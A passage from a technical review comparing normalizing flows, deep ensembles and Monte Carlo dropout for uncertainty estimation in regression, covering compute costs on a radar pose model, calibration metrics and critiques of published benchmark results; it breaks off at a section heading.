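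Computing intervals doesn't require even these draws. *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance* (2026) computes them directly from the Gaussian mixtures formed by 2,048 dropout passes and by a five-member ensemble.

Passes are draws only when each one returns a single value, as in the engineering models of Tangsali and colleagues.

### Radar pose estimation

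*You Only Flow Once* gives the running cost of each part of a regression flow used to locate a person's joints from a radar point cloud. Hands and feet reflect little of the signal and often disappear from a frame, so several poses may fit the same points.

The model takes five consecutive radar frames as input, each merged with the four before it. A transformer with 8.9 million weights turns the radar points into features. The researchers first trained this backbone together with a Gaussian head that predicts correlated joint positions. They then froze both and trained a flow with eight affine coupling layers. The flow's base is a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The flow takes the backbone's features and the Gaussian head's last six pose predictions as context. The past predictions help when a joint drops out of view.

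The comparison included the flow, the Gaussian model on its own, and two diffusion models, DiffPose and mmDiff, which generate each draw by removing noise step by step. DiffPose used the same backbone as the flow, while mmDiff had its own. Every model drew 200 poses per frame on one RTX 3090 Ti GPU, one frame at a time. A GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations.

| Model | GFLOPs per frame | Time per frame |
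|---|---|---|
| Gaussian alone | 27.9 | 6.2 ms |
| Flow | 28.8 | 10.8 ms |
| DiffPose, 25 steps | 64.3 | 25.1 ms |
| mmDiff, 25 random steps | 281.8 | 236.6 ms |

The flow was 22 times faster than mmDiff and 2.3 times faster than DiffPose. The comparison with DiffPose is a fairer measure of the time a flow saves, because both models use the same backbone. mmDiff's backbone alone takes 12.6 ms, longer than the entire flow model.

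The 10.8 ms divide up as follows:

| Part of the flow model | GFLOPs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 27.72 | 4.8 ms |
| Gaussian head | 0.43 | 1.4 ms |
| Network that prepares the flow's context | 0.01 | 2.4 ms |
| Drawing 200 points from the base | 0.00 | 0.1 ms |
| Flow, 200 draws | 0.61 | 2.1 ms |

The backbone accounts for 96% of the operations but only 44% of the time. The network that prepares the context does almost no arithmetic, yet it takes longer than the flow, probably because its many small operations have to run one after another and leave most of the GPU idle. So operation counts predict delay poorly when parts of the model are small.

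Drawing samples in parallel can add little delay, as the mmDiff timings show. A deterministic version produced one pose in three steps, at about 8.4 ms per step. The random version produced 200 poses in 25 steps, at about 8.8 ms per step, even though each step did nearly 200 times as many operations.

#### Calibration

To test calibration, the researchers calculated the share of the 200 draws that lay below the true value of each joint coordinate. If a model is calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The calibration error is the root-mean-square gap between the observed and ideal cumulative frequencies at 100 levels. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals, followed by this error.

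| Test | Flow | Gaussian | DiffPose | mmDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Fi, random split | 94% / 0.038 | 82% / 0.040 | 76% / 0.071 | 65% / 0.119 |
| MM-Fi, new people | 95% / 0.046 | 82% / 0.050 | 75% / 0.078 | 64% / 0.122 |
| MM-Fi, new environment | 90% / 0.025 | 75% / 0.065 | 65% / 0.109 | 51% / 0.160 |
| mmRadPose | 89% / 0.056 | 77% / 0.109 | 61% / 0.145 | 56% / 0.166 |
| mRI | 89% / 0.038 | 71% / 0.099 | 59% / 0.132 | 55% / 0.150 |

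MM-Fi, mmRadPose and mRI are public datasets with 40, 12 and 20 people. The flow had the lowest calibration error in every test, and both diffusion models were badly overconfident. When the researchers held out each of MM-Fi's four environments in turn, the flow's 95% intervals still covered 90% to 95% of true positions. The flow was about as accurate as the best competitor. Its average joint error was the lowest on all three MM-Fi splits above, but mmDiff's was 0.04 cm lower on mmRadPose and 0.12 cm lower on mRI.

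The flow's advantage over the Gaussian is less clear than it appears from the coverage figures. On the random split, their calibration errors are almost equal but in opposite directions. The flow's 50% intervals contained 58% of true positions, and the Gaussian's contained 45%. The flow's average predicted standard deviation was 5.5 cm, nearly twice the Gaussian's 2.9 cm, so much of the improvement in coverage may come from wider predictions rather than a better shape. Rescaling the Gaussian on held-out data would have helped to separate the two effects, but the researchers compared the models without recalibrating them.

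The widths vary sensibly between joints. On mmRadPose, the average standard deviation was 0.4 cm for the lowest spine joint and 9.4 cm for the tip of the left hand. However, the calibration error pools all the coordinates, so intervals that are too wide for one joint can offset intervals that are too narrow for another. It also doesn't measure whether the joints in a single draw form a plausible pose.

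Accuracy and coverage both improved with more draws, but there was little to gain beyond about 100.

#### Layer tests

The researchers also changed one part of the flow at a time. Each cell gives the average joint error in centimetres, then the calibration error. Here, MM-Fi refers to the test on new people.

| Variant | MM-Fi | mmRadPose | mRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 6.37 / 0.056 | 6.15 / 0.061 | 8.98 / 0.072 |
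| 4 layers | 6.26 / 0.080 | 6.29 / 0.061 | 8.49 / 0.024 |
| 8 layers (default) | 6.09 / 0.046 | 6.03 / 0.056 | 8.27 / 0.038 |
| 12 layers | 6.21 / 0.026 | 6.22 / 0.113 | 8.25 / 0.069 |
| Splines instead of affine layers | 6.36 / 0.042 | 6.48 / 0.128 | 8.45 / 0.088 |
| Gaussian base | 6.35 / 0.032 | 6.11 / 0.074 | 8.29 / 0.039 |

Depth has no consistent effect on calibration. Twelve layers gave the lowest calibration error on MM-Fi but the highest of any depth on mmRadPose. Splines are more flexible than affine layers, but they increased the joint error on all three datasets and roughly doubled the predicted standard deviations, to between 10.5 and 11.7 cm. Affine layers may already be flexible enough when dozens of coordinates can influence each other, and splines may be harder to train.

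Removing the earlier pose predictions also increased the joint error on every dataset, by 0.13 to 0.38 cm, but lowered the calibration error on mRI to 0.017.

The default row matches the main results exactly, so these tests used the same test data. If the tests guided the design, the main results are slightly optimistic. Depth adds little to the running time, since eight layers take only 2.1 ms.

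### Five members or 20 passes on the radar model

The radar researchers did not time any ensemble or dropout models, but their measurements are enough for a rough calculation. The calculation assumes that each ensemble member or dropout pass would use the same backbone, and that one GPU would run them in sequence.

| | GFLOPs | Time | Stored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, 200 draws (measured) | 28.8 | 10.8 ms | 19.6 million |
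| Five backbones (calculated) | 139 | 24 ms | 53 million, with Gaussian heads |
| 20 backbone passes (calculated) | 554 | 95 ms | 10.6 million, with a Gaussian head |

The operation counts and times for the ensemble and dropout cover only the backbones, which favors them slightly. The flow still needs only about a fifth of the ensemble's operations and a twentieth of dropout's. Its advantage in time is smaller, since it runs 2.2 times as fast as the ensemble and 8.8 times as fast as dropout.

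Each draw takes 0.61/200, or about 0.0031 GFLOPs, so one backbone pass uses as much compute as roughly 9,000 draws. By this calculation, the flow would use as much compute as five backbones at about 36,000 draws and as much as 20 passes at about 172,000, far more than the few thousand draws that most predictions need. It is less certain how many draws would take as long to run as five backbones. If large batches of draws ran at the same number of operations per second as the backbone, the flow would take as long as five backbones at about 29,000 draws.

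With five GPUs, an ensemble of five complete Gaussian models would be faster than the flow, because the models could run in parallel and each takes 6.2 ms, compared with 10.8 ms for the flow. On one GPU, running the five models in sequence would take about 31 ms, or 32 frames per second, which is adequate for many live uses. Twenty dropout passes would run at about ten frames per second.

The extra backbones also provide an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which a single flow lacks. Someone already running an ensemble can add flows to it with little extra computation. Five complete radar flows that split the 200 draws between them would take about 141 GFLOPs, compared with 139 for the five backbones alone.

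### Training and storage

Tangsali and colleagues set out the corresponding costs for models that predict air pressure and friction on the surface of a car:

| Method | Training runs | Stored models | Model evaluations per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process head | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Gaussian process head replaces the network's last layer with a probabilistic model that outputs a variance directly. The comparison did not include a flow, but a flow would also have a 1 in each of the first two columns and would run its backbone once per car.

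With dropout, the number of model evaluations can grow quickly when each pass has to run the model many times. For car crashes, the researchers used 32 dropout passes at each of 25 moments, or 800 evaluations per simulated crash. Users can reduce the number of passes without retraining, though. In one example of airflow around a wing section, the uncertainty map from 40 passes had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the map from five passes, 0.94 with ten and 0.98 with 20. Ten passes might therefore be enough to find the least certain regions, even if the size of the uncertainty is still noisy.

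Whether dropout or an ensemble takes less computation overall depends on how many predictions the model will make. In *neuralGAM* (2025), which describes software for regression models built from small neural networks, the comparison is between 150 dropout passes and ten ensemble members. If C is the time to train one model and P the time for one pass over the prediction set, the totals are

$$\text{dropout: } C + 150P \qquad\quad \text{ensemble: } 10C + 10P$$

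Dropout uses less compute when C is more than about 16 times P. Training normally takes much longer than that, so dropout uses less compute for a single analysis. It can use more if the model makes predictions for years.

Tangsali and colleagues trained each model on 3,252 cars for 100 epochs (complete passes through the training data). A training step usually takes about three times as much computation as a prediction, because computing gradients takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass. One training run therefore takes about as much computation as 976,000 predictions, and the ensemble needs four more runs than dropout. Dropout needs 15 more evaluations per car than the ensemble, so the ensemble would use less computation overall only after about 260,000 cars. This is a rough estimate, and it would be lower if training used only part of each car's surface.

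Even when dropout passes take less compute, they aren't necessarily a substitute for ensemble members. Tangsali and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in a car's total drag both by treating errors at different surface points as independent and by computing drag separately from each predicted field. The second method gave a standard deviation about 1.1 times as large as the first for dropout, and 15 to 22 times as large for the ensemble. The ensemble members' predictions apparently differ over broad regions of the surface, while most of the variation between dropout passes cancels out when summed over the car. Neither estimate reliably identified the cars with the largest drag errors, so the larger one isn't clearly better.

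### Timings on the same hardware

Direct timings of flows, ensembles and dropout on the same hardware are scarce, and the closest ones use the flow for a different purpose. *Natural Posterior Network* (2021) uses a normalizing flow to measure how common an input's features were in the training data, and this density affects how confident the model's prediction is. The model gives the target itself a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. When predicting the depth of every pixel in indoor photographs, it took 137 ms per batch or image, while the ensemble and dropout each took about 650 ms.

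The ratio of about 4.7 is close to what five backbone runs would give. The researchers timed the ensemble on these photographs but did not score it, because they scored only methods that need a single training run.

*Density-Regression* (Bui and Liu, 2024) also fits a flow to the features and widens a Gaussian prediction where the feature density is low. Bui and Liu report that it was about five times faster than a deep ensemble on three kinds of GPU, and only slightly slower than a single Gaussian network. Both results support the first part of the cost model, in which the number of backbone passes dominates. They do not test the S·h term, because these flows compute one density per input and never draw a value of y.

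### When the ranking changes

#### Small backbones

The flow's advantage disappears when the backbone is small, as it often is for tabular data. *TabResFlow* (Madhusudhanan, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2025) timed three output heads for predicting a single target from tabular inputs, each with a small residual network as its backbone.

| Dataset | Gaussian head | Spline flow | Continuous flow |
|---|---|---|---|
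| Concrete | 0.02 s | 5.1 s | 10.8 s |
| Energy | 0.02 s | 2.9 s | 7.3 s |
| Kin8nm | 0.03 s | 21.2 s | 79.6 s |
| Naval | 0.06 s | 33.1 s | 107.0 s |

Five Gaussian networks would take between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds on these datasets, less than the spline flow by a factor of at least 29. Twenty dropout passes would take at most 1.2 seconds.

Much of the flow's time may be avoidable. Madhusudhanan and colleagues estimate each mean from 1,000 draws, and their timings may include this step. With one target, 20 evenly spaced quantiles usually give an accurate mean. If the draws account for nearly all the time, using these quantiles instead would cut it about fiftyfold, to between 0.06 and 0.7 seconds. The flow and the ensemble would then take about the same time, and the choice between them could depend on the quality of their predictions.

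#### Slow flows

The radar flow is fast partly because it uses coupling layers. The mmRadPose data has 26 joints, or 78 coordinates, so a masked autoregressive layer would need 78 evaluations to sample instead of one. If each evaluation took as long as in the coupling flow, 200 draws would take 163 ms instead of 2.1 ms, longer than 20 sequential backbone passes. The break-even with five backbones would fall from 36,000 draws to about 460. The radar study left autoregressive flows out of its tests for this reason.

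A continuous flow has a similar problem. At the radar flow's speed of about 0.26 ms per layer, a solver that needed 100 evaluations would take about 26 ms, slightly longer than running five backbones. Madhusudhanan and colleagues found the continuous flow two to four times slower than the spline flow, with similar likelihoods on three of the four datasets.

#### Dropout in the last layers

Dropout doesn't have to repeat the whole network. If the random units appear only near the end, the model can compute everything before them once and reuse it. When a fraction φ of the computation comes after the first dropout layer, T passes cost

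$$B\,(1-\varphi+T\varphi)$$

With φ = 5% and 20 passes, the total compute is 1.95B instead of 20B. In the radar model, 20 passes with dropout only in the Gaussian head would take about 36 GFLOPs. Repeating the backbone takes 554 GFLOPs, and the flow takes 28.8.

The drawback of this saving is that the passes can capture uncertainty only about the last layers. If the backbone gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one, the predictions will vary as little across passes as they do for the familiar input. Tangsali and colleagues describe the same weakness in their Gaussian process head.

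*Bayesian Deep Basis Fitting for Depth Completion with Uncertainty* (2021) provides timings for a different last-layer method. The task is to fill in a depth map from measurements at 5% of the pixels. The model treats the weights of its last layer as uncertain and fits them separately to each image. It took 24.0 ms per image, compared with 16.7 ms for a single network with a learned variance and 68.8 ms for an ensemble of five. Fitting the last layer without the Bayesian treatment took 21.8 ms, so the Bayesian treatment added about 2 ms. However, the method was as slow as the ensemble unless some small matrix calculations were moved from the GPU to the CPU.

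#### Ensembles that share weights or training

The depth-completion ensemble consisted of five snapshots, which are copies of the weights saved at different stages of one training run. This avoids extra training runs, but each copy still has to make its own prediction, so predicting with all five took 4.1 times as long as with a single network.

BatchEnsemble saves storage instead. Its members share one large weight matrix in each layer, and each member multiplies that matrix element by element by the product of two small vectors of its own:

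$$W_k = W \odot r_k s_k^{\top}$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate members store five million weights, while five BatchEnsemble members store 1.01 million. Each member still needs its own pass through the network.

Two other designs reduce computation. Packed-Ensembles divide one network into several narrower ones that run side by side. MIMO (multiple input, multiple output) trains one network to process several inputs at once and return a prediction for each. At test time, the user feeds it copies of the same input and combines the predictions.

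*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for these methods, reports their computation in classification tests. Relative to a single network, the costs were:

| Method | Computation per input |
|---|---|
| Single network | 1 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 1.01 |
| MIMO | 1.02 |
| BatchEnsemble | 4 |
| Deep ensemble | 4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10 |

An ensemble whose members share a single network can need almost the same computation as one network, which removes most of the flow's computational advantage. But sharing that network's capacity could make the members less accurate or less diverse. Classification results don't show how well these ensembles estimate the spread of a continuous target.

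Masksembles fall between dropout and ensembles. They use a few dropout masks that are chosen before training and stay fixed. Each mask defines one ensemble member, and all members share one set of weights. Prediction takes one pass per mask, usually far fewer than ordinary dropout needs. If the masks affect only the output layers, the backbone runs only once.

Berry and Meger use fixed masks to build ensembles of flows. In one version, the masks affect only the network that predicts the base distribution, so the members have different Gaussian bases but share the same flow layers. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators* (2023) uses this structure to estimate disagreement between members without drawing samples. Applying the same invertible map to two distributions doesn't change the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them,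 so the method can compare the Gaussian bases with an exact formula. With five members, this takes 20 small calculations, one for each ordered pair. The S·h term disappears if the user needs only the epistemic uncertainty.

#### Distillation

Distillation trains a single network to reproduce an ensemble's predictions. It reduces the compute for each prediction from K·B to about B, but adds a training run to the K runs the ensemble already needs. It therefore makes most sense for a model that will make many predictions or has to run on a small device.

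The distilled network may lose some of the ensemble's quality. *Natural Posterior Network* includes a method that distils both the members' average prediction and their disagreement, though only for classification. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the distilled network was 84% accurate and the ensemble 90%. The distilled network's Brier score, which measures error in the predicted probabilities, was 40.8, compared with 17.3 for the ensemble. It was nearly as good as the ensemble at using epistemic uncertainty to recognise photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar, scoring 81.8 out of 100 compared with the ensemble's 82.5.

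In regression, one could distill an ensemble into a flow by training the flow on samples from the ensemble's pooled prediction. The flow could reproduce the ensemble's total spread with one backbone pass, but it would not separate disagreement between the members from noise in the data.

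## Testing calibration, and results on shared data

A fast model is useful only if its predicted probabilities are right. These are harder to check than a single predicted number, because most datasets contain one target for each input, and one outcome cannot show whether a probability of 90% was right. Every test therefore pools many held-out cases, which were not used to train or select the model.

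### Tests for a single target

The average negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out cases is the broadest test, because any kind of error raises its expected value, but it doesn't show which kind occurred. Outside simulations, nobody knows the lowest achievable value, so the NLL can rank models without showing that the best of them is good. Small differences may also be noise. If the difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 1 nat across cases, the average difference over 101 cases has a standard error of 0.1 nats.

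Coverage has a known target, since 90% intervals should contain 90% of outcomes. Measuring it at several levels is useful because a wrong distribution can have the right coverage at one of them. In the two-branch example at x = 1, the Gaussian with the correct mean and variance has a 71% interval that contains 71% of outcomes, but its 90% interval contains almost all of them and its 50% interval contains only 0.5%.

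Measured coverage has the same standard error as a probability estimated from draws, with test cases in place of draws. For 90% coverage and 101 cases, this is 3 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model will usually score between 84% and 96%. Reducing the error to 1 point takes 900 cases. Averaging over repeated random splits reduces the error less than averaging over independent test sets would, because the splits reuse cases. For example, the common Boston housing benchmark has 506 cases, so twenty random test sets of 101 use each case about four times. The standard error of their average coverage cannot fall much below 1.3 points, the figure for 506 separate cases.

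The probability integral transform (PIT) checks every level at once. It replaces each observed target with the probability that the model gave to lower values, which the radar study estimated from draws. For a flow with one target and an increasing map, the exact value is

$$u = F(y|x) = \Phi\big(f(y;x)\big)$$

If the model is calibrated, the histogram of these values is flat. A U shape means the predictions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are systematically too high or too low. For example, if the predicted standard deviation is half the true one, 26% of the values fall in the lowest tenth of the range, 26% in the highest tenth, and only 5% in each of the two middle tenths. The Gaussian in the two-branch example produces two humps, near 0.16 and 0.84. With 101 cases and ten bars, each bar should hold about ten cases, give or take three,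 so a slightly uneven histogram is normal.

Expected calibration error reduces the histogram to a single number. Let F_U(α) be the share of PIT values at or below α, which should equal α. The L1 and L2 versions are

$$L_1 = \int_0^1 |F_U(\alpha)-\alpha|\,d\alpha, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\int_0^1 \big(F_U(\alpha)-\alpha\big)^2\,d\alpha}$$

L1 cannot exceed 0.5. L2, which the radar study uses, gives large gaps more weight and is never smaller than L1. The model with half the true standard deviation scores 0.102 on L1 and 0.114 on L2. Definitions vary between papers. Gopal, for example, sums the squared gaps at 100 levels without averaging or taking the root, which gives 1.30 for the same model. Even a perfectly calibrated model scores above zero on a finite test set. Its expected squared L2 error is 1/(6n), so its L2 error will be around 0.04 with 101 cases.

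The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), introduced earlier as a training loss, also has its lowest expected value for the true distribution. An equivalent definition is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \big(F(t|x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le t\}\big)^2\,dt$$

where the indicator is 1 if y is at most t and 0 otherwise. Because the CRPS penalises misplaced probability according to its distance from the outcome, it is less sensitive to shape than the NLL. At x = 1 in the two-branch data, the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 4.28, and the Gaussian that misses both branches scores 4.84. That is only 13% worse, although the true density is typically four times as high at the observed target.

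Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, measured for instance by average interval width. It doesn't depend on the observed targets, so it is only useful for comparing models with similar calibration.

### Passing the tests while ignoring the input

Suppose y = 3x + e, where x and e are standard normal. Three models predict y. One is correct, one has the right mean but half the right standard deviation, and one ignores x and always predicts the overall distribution of y, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 10.

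| Model | NLL | Coverage of 90% intervals | L1 error | CRPS | Width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.42 | 90% | 0 | 0.56 | 3.3 |
| Half the standard deviation | 2.23 | 59% | 0.10 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| Ignores x | 2.57 | 90% | 0 | 1.78 | 10.4 |

The last model passes every calibration test exactly, although it has learned nothing about how y depends on x. The problem shows in its NLL, CRPS and interval width. Its NLL and CRPS are even worse than those of the overconfident model, which fails the calibration tests badly. A calibration result therefore means little without one of these scores.

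Splitting the test cases by x also reveals that the model ignoring x is miscalibrated at particular inputs. Its 90% intervals contain nearly every outcome near x = 0 but only 21% of outcomes near x = 2.

### Checking subgroups

Conditional coverage means that intervals contain the right share of outcomes for each kind of input, as well as on average. Researchers can test it on groups of cases but not at every x. Dewolf (2024), in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification*, simulated targets whose standard deviation was a tenth of their mean. He compared 90% intervals of constant width with intervals scaled by the true standard deviation on 20 test sets of 1,000 cases, then split the cases into three equal groups by variance.

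| Intervals | All cases | Low variance | Medium variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 90.5% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| Scaled | 90.2% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 89.8% |

The constant-width intervals look fine overall because they are too wide for the easy cases and too narrow for the hard ones.

The result also depends on how the cases are grouped. Dewolf repeated the test with a model whose variance estimates were wrong, and grouped the cases by those estimates. Each group then contained cases with both low and high true variance, and the constant-width intervals covered 90.5% in all three. Someone who checked only those groups would have wrongly concluded that the coverage was right for every kind of input. It is safer to also group cases by variables that don't come from the model, such as location, season or an important input.

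Estimates are noisier for smaller groups. For a group containing a third of 101 cases, the standard error is about 5 points, and with 20 groups, one is likely to be two standard errors off by chance. Dewolf suggests plotting the distribution of errors for each group (scaled errors if the intervals are scaled), or using resampling to test whether the relevant quantiles differ between groups.

### Several targets

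With several targets, one can compute a PIT histogram for each, but flat histograms don't show that the model has captured how the targets depend on each other. Suppose two targets are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and the model predicts two independent standard normals. Both histograms are flat, but the model's 90% interval for the sum of the targets contains only 77% of outcomes. The mistake does show up in the NLL, which is on average 0.83 nats higher than under the true distribution.

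Using the joint cumulative probability instead does not work, because it isn't uniform even for a perfect model. If the two targets were independent, a perfect model's probability that both fall below their observed values would be the product of two independent uniform numbers, which is below 0.5 about 85% of the time.

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2025), in *Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows*, describe the usual solution. One chooses a function that turns each vector of targets into a single number, then checks whether the number for the observed vector looks like a typical draw from the model. (Their own proposal uses the distance of the latent vector from the centre, which they also use to correct the flow.)

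Highest-density-region calibration uses the predicted density as this function. For each test case, let v be the probability that a draw from the model has a higher density than the observed target. The target lies in the model's 90% highest-density region exactly when v is at most 0.9. So if v is uniformly distributed across the test cases, highest-density regions at every probability level have the right coverage. The draws used to find a flow's highest-density region also give v, which is the share of draws with a higher density than the observed target.

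In the correlated example, the model's highest-density regions are circles. The 50% circle contains 59% of outcomes and the 90% circle contains 88%. The test therefore detects the error, but checking only the 90% circle could easily miss it.

This test also misses some errors. In the two-branch data, for example, a model might give each branch half the probability when 90% of outcomes fall in the lower one. Because the two branches have the same shape, the model's density at a target depends only on the target's distance from the centre of its branch, and v is exactly uniform. The ordinary PIT would clearly show this error. It therefore makes sense to run both tests, and to check the PIT of any combination that users care about, such as a total.

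### A flow on the errors of a dropout network

Sosa Marco, Kirwan and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Regression using Contextualised Normalizing Flows*, tested a method called MCNF, which adds a flow to a trained dropout network without retraining it. They presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. The method works as follows:

1. Run the network 50 times with dropout on. The mean and log-variance of the outputs, together with the network's averaged internal features, form the flow's context.
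2. Train a flow with two spline layers on the prediction errors. Each error is the target minus the output of one randomly chosen dropout pass, and each training round chooses again.
3. To predict, draw an error from the flow and add it to the output of a randomly chosen pass.

The base network had two hidden layers and a dropout rate of 10%, and predicted the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The researchers used six public tables, two synthetic datasets and a set of 829 drug-like molecules, for which the base model was a graph neural network. They ran each test 20 times, with a new 80:20 split each time.

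The table gives the coverage and median width of 90% intervals. "Flow only" leaves out the resampling of dropout errors. CQR (conformalized quantile regression) adjusts the base network's quantiles using held-out cases.

| Dataset | Dropout alone | Flow only | MCNF | CQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.73 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.28 | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.96 / 0.82 |
| Concrete | 0.60 / 0.29 | 0.81 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.49 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
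| Abalone | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.87 / 0.51 | 0.89 / 0.51 | 0.90 / 0.57 |
| Protein | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.89 / 1.67 | 0.93 / 1.78 | 0.90 / 1.83 |
| Wave energy | 0.83 / 0.009 | 0.81 / 0.006 | 0.94 / 0.013 | 0.90 / 0.010 |
| Superconductivity | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.68 | 0.91 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.85 |
| Synthetic, with outliers | 0.24 / 0.35 | 0.91 / 3.37 | 0.93 / 3.32 | 0.92 / 3.63 |
| Synthetic, several peaks | 0.54 / 0.14 | 0.88 / 0.38 | 0.95 / 0.44 | 0.91 / 0.42 |
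| Solubility | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.83 / 1.02 | 0.89 / 1.18 | 0.92 / 1.70 |

Dropout's coverage is low partly because the researchers left out the noise term that the original method adds to each pass, so the intervals reflect only the disagreement between passes. With unlimited data, they should shrink towards zero width however noisy the targets are. A fairer comparison would have used Kendall and Gal's version, in which each pass also predicts a variance.

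The flow-only results don't come from a plain flow either, because the context still contained the dropout mean and variance. Coverage fell furthest short on the small Boston, Concrete and Solubility datasets, and on Wave energy, where it varied widely between runs. A likely reason for the shortfall on the small datasets is that the flow learned from the network's errors on its training cases, which are usually smaller than its errors on new ones.

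Resampling the dropout errors widened the intervals and largely closed this gap, though perhaps partly by accident. The method counts the dropout spread twice, once in the errors that the flow learns and again when it adds an error to a random pass. If the noise has variance s² and the passes have variance v, the draws have variance of roughly s² + 2v. The extra width may be offsetting the overfitting, and training the flow on held-out errors would have helped to test this.

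MCNF's intervals were narrower than CQR's on seven of the nine datasets, all except Wave energy and the synthetic data with several peaks. The comparison on Boston is weak because CQR had only about 20 cases for its adjustment and its interval width varied greatly between runs. The Protein results are more informative. The two methods had similar median widths, but MCNF's widths varied much more between inputs, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.34 and 2.39, compared with 0.71 and 2.25 for CQR. This variation is a desirable result of a flexible density if the intervals are narrow where the outcome is easier to predict, but the study doesn't report the subgroup coverage needed to check this.

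The reported errors in the predicted median are also much smaller for MCNF and dropout than for the quantile methods. On Boston, the error is 0.078 for dropout alone and 0.315 for the base network. Dropout alone resamples that same network's median output, so better prediction does not easily explain the fourfold gap, which may come from how the errors were calculated.

MCNF still gave coverage close to 90% on three datasets when the researchers deliberately used an undertrained base network, though the intervals were wider. The researchers also say that MCNF takes less computation than dropout, but they give no timings. This is plausible for their comparison, since MCNF used 50 passes and the dropout baseline used 1,000. It would probably not be true if dropout used only 20 or so passes, as it often does in practice.

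### Other comparisons on public datasets

#### A flow feeding a dropout predictor

*HybridFlow* (Van Katwyk and Bergen, 2025) combines the two methods differently. It trains a masked autoregressive flow, then feeds the flow's latent vector, along with x, into a separate predictor with dropout. The variance of 100 draws from the flow gives the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between dropout passes gives the epistemic uncertainty. The latent vector of a new case is unknown at prediction time, so the method uses the mean of the base distribution.

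In one test, the models estimated depth from indoor photographs, with 795 images for training and 654 for testing. The baselines were a Gaussian network with dropout and an ensemble of five Gaussian networks.

| Method | Mean squared error | NLL | CRPS | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian with dropout | 0.129 | 7.39 | 2.71 | 97% | 4.04 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.166 | 8.18 | 3.17 | 91% | 3.87 |
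| HybridFlow | 0.058 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 99% | 4.76 |

The improvement is large, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from the flow. Van Katwyk and Bergen trained HybridFlow's predictor on a loss designed for depth estimation, but trained the Gaussian networks on the likelihood. A plain predictor with no uncertainty estimate reached an error of 0.057, so training on the likelihood seems to have made the Gaussian networks less accurate. They also kept some ensemble members that had trained badly. HybridFlow uses only the variance of the flow's draws, so the test provides little evidence about the value of a flexible distribution shape.

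HybridFlow had the lowest NLL on 11 of 12 standard tabular benchmarks, each run with 20 random splits. On Concrete it scored 2.40, compared with 3.55 for the ensemble and 3.65 for the Gaussian with dropout. However, the Gaussian's intervals were 177 units wide on average, although its typical error was about 6. A Gaussian whose standard deviation matched that error would have 95% intervals only 24 units wide, narrower than HybridFlow's 40, and would probably have scored much better. On Carbon, the one dataset where HybridFlow lost, its NLL was 52, compared with about −3 for the Gaussian models.

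#### Likelihoods for tabular flows

Madhusudhanan and colleagues compared their spline flow with deep ensembles on nine tabular datasets, and the flow had the lower NLL on eight. They took the ensembles' scores from earlier papers, so the flow and the ensembles differ in network, tuning and year as well as in method. Reusing published scores is common practice. *NGBoost* (2019), which introduced a boosted-tree method for probabilistic regression, also reused published results for dropout and ensembles.

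For some datasets they also give the CRPS, with boosted trees (CatBoost) as the rival.

| Dataset | Deep ensemble, NLL | Boosted trees, NLL / CRPS | Spline flow, NLL / CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 3.06 | 3.06 / 2.24 | 2.90 / 2.52 |
| Power | 2.79 | 2.72 / 1.68 | 2.60 / 1.96 |
| Protein | 2.83 | 2.73 / 1.90 | 1.95 / 1.78 |
| Wine | 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.34 | −0.85 / 0.34 |

On Concrete and Power, the ranking depends on the score. The largest gap in likelihood is on Wine, where the CRPS shows no difference. Wine's targets are whole-number quality grades, and flows can form spikes on discrete targets, which probably explains much of the gap. Protein is better evidence for the flow, because the flow does better on both scores.

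In their largest test, which used about 2.2 million used-car records, the flow did worse on likelihood than a Gaussian head on the same kind of backbone. For the February 2024 test period, the flow's NLL was 9.03 and the Gaussian head's was 8.25. The Gaussian head also had the lower NLL in the other two periods, but the flow was better at ranking its predictions by reliability. To test this, the researchers started with only the predictions that had the smallest standard deviations, then gradually added the rest. The flow's average percentage error over the whole sequence was lower than the Gaussian head's in all three periods.

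Some of the gaps in favor of flows have causes other than the shape of the density. On Kin8nm, a dataset on the movement of a robot arm, Madhusudhanan and colleagues report an NLL of −1.29 for the flow and 0.76 for the same network with a Gaussian head. Yet the ensemble, whose members also output Gaussians, scored −1.20. The 0.76 therefore seems more likely to result from poor training or a difference in units than from the Gaussian assumption.

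Other benchmarks cover only part of this comparison. *Torch-Uncertainty* includes regression tests of dropout, ensembles and several simple output distributions, but no flows. Deep ensembles did best in those tests. *Bayesian Active Learning By Distribution Disagreement* (2025) applies dropout to flows on four real datasets, but it tests how well these models choose new training examples.

#### A flow against a Gaussian and dropout

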